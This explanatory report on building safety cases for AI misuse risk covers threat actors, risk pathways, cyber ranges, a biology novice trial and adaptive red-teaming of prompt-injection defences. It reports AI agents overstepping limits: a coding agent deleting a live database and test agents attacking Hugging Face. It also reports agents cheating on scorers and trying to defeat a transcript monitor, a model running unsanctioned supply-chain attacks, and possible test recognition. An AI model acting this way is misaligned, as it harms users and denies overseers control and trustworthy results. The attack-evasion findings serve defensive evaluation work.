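A company can recruit people who are better than a novice at misusing its assistant, but it probably can't recruit people who are better at it than a state's intelligence service. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a misuse evaluation works only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a nation-state. Any shortfall is also hard to estimate because states keep their capabilities secret.

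Evaluators have some advantages. The developer can give them a version of the model without safety training, or train it further to bring out dangerous abilities. But an attacker who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can do the same, and so can anyone else if the developer publishes the weights.

Better tools can make the same model much more capable. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When another team gave the model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. If one group of researchers can improve this much on another's result, a red team's failure to elicit a dangerous capability is weak evidence about what a state could do.

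Barnett and Thiergart also give a reason to worry less about states: a state with its own experts may find it easier to pursue its goal directly than to coax help out of an AI system no better than those experts. This reason gets weaker as AI systems become more capable or make attacks much cheaper. The company could reasonably leave states out of its safety case for now, but it would have to say so and explain why its assistant adds little to what states can already do. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the sub-claim that only novices on one pathway could raise the risk covers the exclusion of states. That sub-claim depends on expert assessment of the capability tests.

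### Harm without a malicious user

All of this assumes that someone wants to cause harm, but AI agents can also cause harm while doing what an ordinary user asked. In 2025, for example, with no attacker involved, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to make changes without permission.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents and rebuilt 96 of the incidents as offline simulations. For nearly all of the simulations, they also built a matched control, a copy without the hazard reported as the cause. They then ran five current models in both versions. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of the control sessions.

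The harm rates depended heavily on whether there was an attacker and what that attacker could do:

| Model | No attacker | Injected instructions | Malicious components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

The term "an attacker" is too vague for a safety evaluation, because someone who can plant text in a web page and someone who can publish a malicious tool pose very different risks to the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page or an email, but it caused harm in 62% of sessions where the user installed a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval. It also caused harm in 26% of sessions with no attacker, so a company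 that had tested only for untrusted instructions could have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

Wang and colleagues built each simulation around something that had already gone wrong and put the hazard in the agent's path every time, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models cause harm in normal use. They used one basic agent program for most of the work, and a company's own product might behave differently.

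Their collection of incidents also suggests that researchers concentrate on attacks, although most of the harm that users report is accidental. Of 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, 88 involved an adversary. Of 72 incidents that caused harm in the real world, 62 had no attacker. Public reports are an uneven sample, and successful attackers have reason to stay unnoticed, so the true share of accidents may be lower. Even so, a company that tests its agent only against attackers would miss most of the harmful incidents in this collection.

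### Agents that go beyond their task

An agent can also do something nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

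METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the incident began when agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents took part in the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

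METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. The conclusion about motive is harder to establish than the existence of the messages because it depends on interpreting the written reasoning of the agents under investigation.

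In September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

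AISI ran these tests with Astra's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this behaviour, switched off, so the 29.2% can't be used as a rate for the deployed service. AISI also warns that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

### Naming the model or an accident as the source

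The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues rules out the model as a source of large-scale harm, on the grounds that the assistant can't cause it autonomously. This may be enough for an assistant that only answers questions. A company that lets the assistant run commands or make payments needs a separate claim, with its own tests, about what the model might do unprompted. OpenAI now treats a model's misaligned actions as a separate pathway to harm in both internal development and external deployment. A developer can't wait until the release decision to consider the model as a threat actor, since the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test.

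Most of the eight items can be adapted to a model. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the goal was a passing score. Time and money become the length of a run and its computing budget. Access means the tools and networks the model can reach, and the number of accounts becomes the number of copies running at once.

Those copies may cooperate. The risk estimate by Clymer and colleagues treats each novice's attempt as independent, which would have been a bad assumption for 700 agents sharing their results. Wang and colleagues recreated the start of the incident with 70 agents, 35 of which lacked a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 used it to ask for their key. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. A company testing for this kind of threat would therefore have to run many agents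 together, with the same shared services they will have when deployed.

An account of what the threat actor knows about the safeguards should include its mistaken beliefs. METR found that agents worked hard to defeat a check on their transcripts that, as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never put in place. The company has to consider both what its monitoring does and what the model could infer about it.

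Expertise is the hardest item to carry over from a novice to an autonomous model. With a novice, the company can hire people who are better at the task. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this fails for an autonomous model, which might use abilities that its evaluators never managed to bring out, or perform badly in a test on purpose. Evaluators can give the model a chance to misbehave when it seems that nobody is watching. This can reveal a problem, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. A clean result therefore supports a weaker claim for an autonomous model than for a novice.

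An accident has no actor, so the company has to describe the situation instead. Wang and colleagues break an incident into the task, the environment, the hazard, the agent's action and the harm. They then compare the two versions of the simulation:

effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

In the Replit case, the hazard was a set of software tests that shared a database with the live site. Current models deleted the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. This is good evidence that the shared database caused the deletions in the simulation, and the company can look for the same setup in its own product. To estimate the risk, the company would also need to know how many of its customers have this setup.

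## Tracing the steps from a technical failure to harm

After a jailbreak gets a dangerous answer out of the company's assistant, the novice still has to recognise that the answer is right, obtain what it calls for, do the work, and finish before anyone intervenes. A risk pathway lists these steps to harm in order. For each step, the company needs to know how likely the novice is to complete it and how much the assistant changes that likelihood.

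### Working back from the harm

The company works backward from the harm, asking at each step what the attacker must have done just before, until it reaches the technical failure. Suppose the harm is the theft of customer records from a small firm. To take the records, the novice must control a machine that can reach them. To control that machine, they must have moved there from the first machine they broke into. To break into the first machine, they need usable help, which the assistant gives only if its safeguards fail.

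In forward order, the pathway looks like this:

| Step | Could the assistant help? | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The novice gets usable help past the safeguards | This is the technical failure | Red-teaming of the deployed service |
| The novice gets into the network | Yes | Tests of single hacking skills |
| The novice moves through the network to the records | Yes | Tests of whole attacks on a simulated network |
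| Nobody stops the novice in time | Perhaps | Tests with active defenders |
| The novice sells or publishes the records | Little | Data on past thefts |

Starting from the harm discourages the company from testing a skill just because it is easy to test. It also shows which steps the company has no evidence for.

A pathway to harm usually has branches, since an attacker may have several ways into a network. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of simulated attacks for testing AI models, represents these branches with attack trees, which record what each step requires and which earlier steps it depends on. An attacker needs only one branch to work, so an estimate of risk based on a single branch will be too low.

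### Multiplying the steps

The probability that an attempt goes all the way to harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | steps 1 to n − 1)

The vertical bar means "given". Each probability after the first is the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier steps will complete the next one, with the time and money they have left and the results they have so far.

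Measuring each step separately can give a wrong estimate of how many people could complete them all. Suppose half of novices can complete step A and half can complete step B. If the two skills are unrelated, a quarter of novices can do both, but if the same people are good at both, half can. A company that tested each step on a different group of novices and multiplied the results would get 25% in either case, which is half the true figure in the second.

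Small differences per step also add up over a long chain. With 32 steps, a 95% chance at each, and independent failures, the chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. At 90% per step it would be 3%, and at 99% it would be 72%. Other assumptions change the 19% just as much:

| Assumption, starting from 95% per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step, independent failures | 19% |
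| One retry after a failed step, which works half the time | 44% |
| One retry after a failed step, which works 95% of the time | 92% |
| Ten independent attempts at the whole chain | 88% that at least one finishes |
| The same 95% of attackers succeed at every step | 95% |

A long chain of steps from a technical failure to harm is weak grounds for reassurance unless the company knows what happens when an attempt at a step fails. Retrying is less useful against a target with good monitoring.

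### From a risk model to a safety claim

The cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues connects a pathway to harm with test results. In its example risk model, the AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next skill tier up.

The developer turns that risk model into proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The developer also needs a threshold for each set, based on what people in each skill tier score without the AI system. Goemans and colleagues prefer to get these baselines from experiments with people but also accept expert estimates.

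Next the developer chooses the test settings. People might work through the tasks with the system in a chat window, or the system might work as an agent, alone or with occasional hints. The template allows for several settings because someone with technical skills could build an agent that does better on the tasks than they would by chatting with the system.

If the system stays below the threshold in every setting, the developer can argue that it fails the proxy tasks, so it can't raise a non-expert to the apprentice tier, and therefore this risk model is not a concern. Each step of this argument can be wrong. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the system does badly on. Skills may also interact, so a system that falls short on each set of challenges could still be useful in an attack that combines those skills.

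Developers following the template test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. That reasoning is less reliable for AI than for people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

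The template treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work could give each claim a probability and carry those probabilities through the argument. But they keep their top-level threshold qualitative because they don't think anyone can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. For now, the product formula is probably more useful for finding the step with the weakest evidence than for the number it produces.

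The company in the example can't argue that its assistant is unable to cause harm, but it can still use the method to find out which steps the assistant helps with and which remain hard.

### Finding the expensive steps

An AI system changes little if it helps only with a step of a cyberattack that is already easy. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the steps that make attacks difficult. They argue that the main risk is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money or skill those steps require.

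The researchers chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware, from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and data on past incidents. To estimate costs, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts how many days of work and how much money a median-skilled Google security expert would need to repeat each phase of 13 major historical attacks without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They call a phase a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

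Weaponization (preparing the tools for the attack) was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installation (establishing a lasting presence on the target's machines) took only 3%. If AI eliminated the resources needed for weaponization, the average attack would still require about 64% of its original resources.

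The estimates assume a skilled attacker, so the company would need a separate analysis for a novice. An expert may spend two days on a phase that a novice could never complete, and help with that phase would make the attack possible for the novice.

The estimates are also fragile. At most two experts made the initial estimates for each attack. For the last phase, in which the attacker acts to achieve their goal, excluding one case, the 2020 SolarWinds attack, lowers the average cost from $525,000 to $16,500.

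Rodriguez and colleagues then matched 50 unpublished challenges to the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of them. That score is out of date, but the breakdown is still informative. The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 6.25% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. They found that existing evaluations gave much more attention to exploitation than to operational security. The framework is meant to produce a score for how much AI reduces an attacker's costs, but the published results are mostly success rates on challenges, and there is no formula for converting them into money saved.

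### Testing one step or the whole chain

Tests of single steps are easy to run and grade, and they can target a known bottleneck. A test of the whole chain shows whether a model can continue from its own earlier results, even when they contain mistakes.

Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to combine tasks in sequence or fix their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. These failures suggest the opposite, because a model that can't join the steps together is less dangerous than its single-task scores imply. Single-task tests would underestimate the risk from a model that can find another route when one step fails.

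Tests on two sets of simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, show where AI agents tend to fail in a chain of attack steps. *RangeFactory* (2026) covers 287 attack chains in 1,148 variants and finds that agents are better at getting into a network than at sustaining the attack afterwards. Agents did better when they had more information about the task, so a tester has to decide how much of it a real attacker would have. The chains are linear and rely on publicly known vulnerabilities.

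*AgentCyberRange* (2026) also reports failures in the steps after entry and results that varied between repeated runs. Its agents triggered honeypots (decoy systems set up to catch intruders) and left signs that could alert defenders. An attacker who did this on a real network could lose access, but a score that counts only completed steps would not reflect this risk.

### The UK institute's 32-step network

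AISI built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company network with four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

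Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. The two results for Mythos Preview don't by themselves show that the newer version is better at this range, but the newer version also completed a second range that the older one had failed.

The April result also shows why the average share of steps completed differs from the chance of success at each step. The model completed an average of 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. Using 69% as the chance of success at each step would put its chance of finishing at 0.69³², or less than 1 in 100,000, yet it finished three times in ten. The 69% isn't the conditional probability of completing a step once the model reaches it, because a run that stops at step 18 never attempts the remaining 14 steps.

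A stalled run is difficult to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview failed the second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking such equipment. By May, the newer version had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that you can't tell from the record of completed steps whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

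Evaluators could get better evidence by starting some runs from each milestone. They could then measure how well the model performs the later steps even if it rarely reaches them, though a neatly prepared starting point may be easier than the state in which the model would have left the network.

An attempt can also stall because its computing budget runs out. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might get further.

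The range results support the claim that these models can attack a small, weakly defended network on their own once they have been given access, but they don't show whether the models could gain that access themselves. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The hardened network that newer OpenAI models later got through had no security team either. For the fourth step in the table, where nobody stops the novice in time, the company still has only indirect evidence, such as the honeypots that agents triggered in *AgentCyberRange*.

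Evaluators need to check even the steps a model completes. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the end of a cyber range through a shortcut that real networks don't have, it hasn't shown that it can do the steps in between.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Pathways to biological harm include physical work, which a simulated network can't test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

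The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The researchers and a separate panel of forecasters had expected far more people to finish:

| | With AI | Internet only |
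|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result, core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Result, cell culture only | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

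The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, although the estimated probability of a benefit is about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

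Like success rates, estimates of uplift for single steps don't simply multiply along a chain. The study's model gives an estimated uplift of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, whereas multiplying the single-task estimate of 1.42 across the three tasks would give about 2.9.

The AI group did get further. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members succeeded. This is consistent with AI helping people start a task even if a later obstacle still stops most of them. In molecular cloning, for instance, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

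For a safety case, the trial supports only the claim that, in mid-2025, chatbots didn't produce a large increase in the share of novices who could finish these tasks within eight weeks. It doesn't show that the uplift was zero. The 5.2% doesn't measure the chance that a novice with AI could make a virus from start to finish, because the researchers provided a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. For virus production, they supplied the DNA that participants needed, so a mistake in cloning didn't carry over. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

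### How quickly a reassuring result goes out of date

Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That benchmark measured what the model could do on a screen, while the trial measured whether novices could use such help to do laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a second study with human participants, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of on-screen biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and found substantial uplift. The two studies are compatible if the obstacle is physical skill, but they also used different tasks, so they can't isolate the cause.

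Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, but a newer test in cybersecurity shows how much can change in under a year. RAND had given people hacking challenges and chatbots from August 2025, and found no statistically significant uplift. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work on them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, on the same challenges, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

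The retest changed both the model and the way people used it, so it can't show which mattered more. RAND's researchers also operated the agent themselves rather than testing a new group of novices, using simple prompts and occasionally helping when a process froze. The retest is still strong evidence against relying on the earlier result, because a person no longer had to do the steps that had stopped the earlier participants.

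Something similar may happen to parts of the biological pathway. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work autonomously, and that they let experts test many more designs. A trial of novices using chatbots covers neither. For every claim that a step is too hard, the company should therefore state which model version and way of using it the claim applies to, and set a date to review it.

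### Comparing the assistant with tools the novice already has

Marginal risk is the part of the risk that a particular release adds:

marginal risk = risk with the assistant and existing tools − risk with existing tools alone

Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of success using only the internet, 3% after adding a model that anyone can download, and 3.5% after adding the company's assistant as well. The total increase over the internet alone is 1.5 percentage points, of which the assistant adds 0.5.

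The trial by Hong and colleagues measured what AI as a whole adds, because its control group had no AI. A company deciding whether to deploy one more assistant also needs a control group with the AI tools that are already available.

Those tools improve quickly. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In tests of models from 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If this pattern continues, an ability that only the company's assistant offers today may be freely available within a year, without the company's safeguards. AISI cautions that its results cover only cyber abilities and don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

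Marginal risk can be misused as an argument for release. If five companies each add half a percentage point, each can truthfully say that it adds little, but together they raise the novice's original 2% to 4.5%. The company should report both the increase over existing tools and the increase over the original 2%, and count an existing tool only if the novice could get it and make it work.

### Missing pathways and expert guesses

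If several separate pathways lead to the same harm and each is unlikely, the total risk is roughly the sum of their probabilities. Leaving one out makes the total too low, however carefully the developer measured the others. Goemans and colleagues write that perhaps the core challenge for safety cases is uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so a developer may need a government's help to learn of them.

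For new kinds of attack, their template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. They say this could fail because harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, or because the developer would have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

Tests sometimes reveal a pathway by accident. In RAND's retest, one AI model used progress that another model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. A pathway based on the assumption that every attacker starts from an untouched system would miss this. The company could look for similar surprises by reading transcripts of successful runs and checking whether the model followed the expected steps.

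Where no test exists, the company has to ask experts, whose estimates can be far off. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but it made no clear difference. The researchers expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, but more than half of the control group managed it. The first error overstated the risk and the second understated it, so the company can't correct for such errors by assuming that experts are always too pessimistic.

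The company can at least record which steps rest on judgment, ask experts for ranges, and see how much the result changes across them. If an expert estimates the probability of one step at 1% to 20% and the other steps stay fixed, the estimate for the whole pathway varies by a factor of 20. A new experiment would help most at that step. The company could also ask its experts to predict the results of upcoming tests, and give less weight to the judgments of those who predict badly.

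## Testing the deployed safeguards with attacks designed for them

The first step on the novice's pathway is getting past the safeguards to obtain usable help, which the company can test directly on its own service. The result will depend heavily on whether testers design attacks for these safeguards or reuse attacks that worked elsewhere.

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 2.5 model with both reused attacks and attacks designed for it, and got very different results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the model to resist instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a document. The company first reused attacks it had built against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. Over 1,799 test prompts, their success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. It then built new attacks against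 Gemini 2.5 itself. In a scenario where the attacker tries to steal a passport number through a shared calendar event, the best of these succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% on the old model.

Researchers usually call fresh attacks like these "adaptive". The two tests covered different scenarios, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% isn't purely the effect of adapting the attacks. The training also helped in a similar scenario using email, where the best attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. The improvement was much smaller in the calendar scenario, possibly because the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Still, Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped after the first test.

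### Earlier failures with image classifiers

Researchers had already made this mistake with programs that recognise images. An attacker can make tiny changes to a picture so that the program misclassifies it, and by 2018 many papers claimed to have a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven of them hid the gradient, the signal an attack program uses to choose its next change, but left the underlying weakness in place. This stopped the standard attack programs. Athalye and colleagues then wrote attacks that worked without a clean gradient and got past six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

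Researchers responded by testing more of their defences with attacks adapted to them. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defences and got past all of them.

A common error was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that nobody can fully automate adapted attacks, because each one needs tuning to its defence. The company can therefore learn little from a supplier's report of "adaptive testing" until the supplier explains what it adapted and how.

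Adapted attacks don't defeat every defence. One defence in the 2018 study trained the classifier on attacks generated during training, and it held up well enough that Athalye and colleagues did not dispute the claims made for it.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for language models. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included protective instructions, training on known attacks, filters around the model, and secrets that the attacker isn't supposed to know. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work from several automated methods and a public competition. Their attacks succeeded more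 than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

They tested eight of the defences with the same automated search, which proposes an attack, sees how the defended system responds and tries to improve on it. One of the eight, MetaSecAlign, is itself a specially trained model, and the search succeeded against it in 96% of cases. The other seven can be added to an existing model, and these are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while an attacker tries to redirect it:

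| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adapted search succeeds | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
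| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard still does best against the adapted search, but the agent completes only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. A company that saw only the fixed-attack column would not learn either fact.

A fixed attack can also make a defence that does nothing look effective. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack succeeded in 0% of cases even with no defence installed, while the adapted search succeeded in 75%. A company that tested any defence on that model with the fixed attack would have measured a 0% success rate for the attack.

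These results cover 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out one promising type, in which the agent commits to a plan before it sees any untrusted material, so hidden instructions usually can't change what it does. The attack would have failed against this design in most of their scenarios. However, such an agent can't do tasks where the next action depends on what it reads. Nasr and colleagues also used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank all 12.

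More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the public competition. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 attempts per scenario. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people try. The individual scores are the closer comparison for a novice working alone, but the company should use the group's combined success rate of 100% if attackers share their methods.

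### Running the evaluation

For the company's assistant, an adapted evaluation would have seven steps:

1. The company freezes the configuration it plans to deploy. It records the model version, instructions, filters, tools and account rules, and repeats the affected tests if any of these changes. It also records each filter's threshold. A stricter threshold usually blocks more attacks and more ordinary requests, so the testers must use the threshold that customers will get.

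2. It states what the attacker knows and can see. An attacker may know how the safeguards work, have a copy to practise on, or see a filter's confidence score after each attempt. Most customers see only the final answer. In the Gemini tests, the attacker could know what the user was likely to ask for, but not the private data.

3. It defines success as a completed harmful task. Shi and colleagues counted an attack only if Gemini issued a working command that sent the right private data to the attacker. If the model merely wrote the command out as text, the attack had failed. For the assistant, success would be a full set of answers that the novice could use.

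4. It sets the budget and the stopping rule before anyone starts. The budget comes from the description of the threat actor. The stopping rule should also cover the awkward case in which time runs out while the red team is making progress, since a zero means much less then.

5. The red team attacks the whole service, using several methods. In the calendar scenario, one automated attack on Gemini 2.5 never succeeded, another succeeded 59.6% of the time, and a third reached 94.6%. A team that had used only the first would have reported a perfect result.

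6. Someone checks the successes by hand, and the team tries each successful method on new cases. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving its goal, and in one test theirs did. Shi and colleagues developed their attacks on one set of invented conversations and measured them on another.

7. The company reports success against effort. A table of success rates after 10, 100 and 800 attempts, or after one, ten and 100 hours, is much more useful than a single rate.

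The team also needs to check whether its attacks are effective. It can start by running them on the assistant without safeguards, where they should succeed. Athalye and colleagues, who worked on images, list other warning signs: attackers with more access do worse, random guessing finds successes that a directed search misses, or loosening the limits on the attacker doesn't help.

Adapting an attack to a defence can make it less effective. Shi and colleagues tested adapted and unadapted versions of three attacks on eight defences, and the unadapted version did better in eight of the 24 comparisons. They suspect that the defences in those cases gave the attack program confusing feedback without making the model any safer, the same problem Athalye and colleagues found in 2018. The company should therefore keep the unadapted attacks in the test and count the best result from either kind.

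### Measuring effort

A defence that the red team eventually beats may still be useful if beating it takes long enough. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers estimate how much effort a malicious user would need to evade the safeguards, because that estimate, unlike a success rate alone, can go into a model of the overall risk.

The effort a defence adds depends on how much work each attempt takes. In the table above, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts before the first success from 13 to 46. If a program makes the attempts, the extra 33 cost very little. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on building a highly successful attack against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so even a tenfold increase would be trivial for a novice with $30,000. If a person has to spend a day on each attempt, the extra 33 add more than a month. The median also leaves out the scenarios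 where the search never succeeded, so it understates the effort when a defence stops many attacks.

Total hours can also mislead, because they don't show how long each person worked. Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters from Anthropic, went through an estimated 3,000 hours or more of red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets a model to answer almost any harmful request. That is a strong result by the standards of published work. But if 100 people split 3,000 hours evenly, each would work only 30, too few to learn some of what one person could learn in 3,000. The company should report individual hours as well as the total, and compare the individual figures with the weeks its novice is prepared to spend.

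### When the tested system is not the deployed system

This effort is wasted if testers attack something other than the service customers will use. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found a version of this problem in the test code that researchers share.

In some attacks, the user disguises a harmful request, so a deployed filter receives only the disguised version. In some tests of these attacks, however, the code also gives the defence the original request in plain words. This makes the attacks far easier to stop than they would be in real use.

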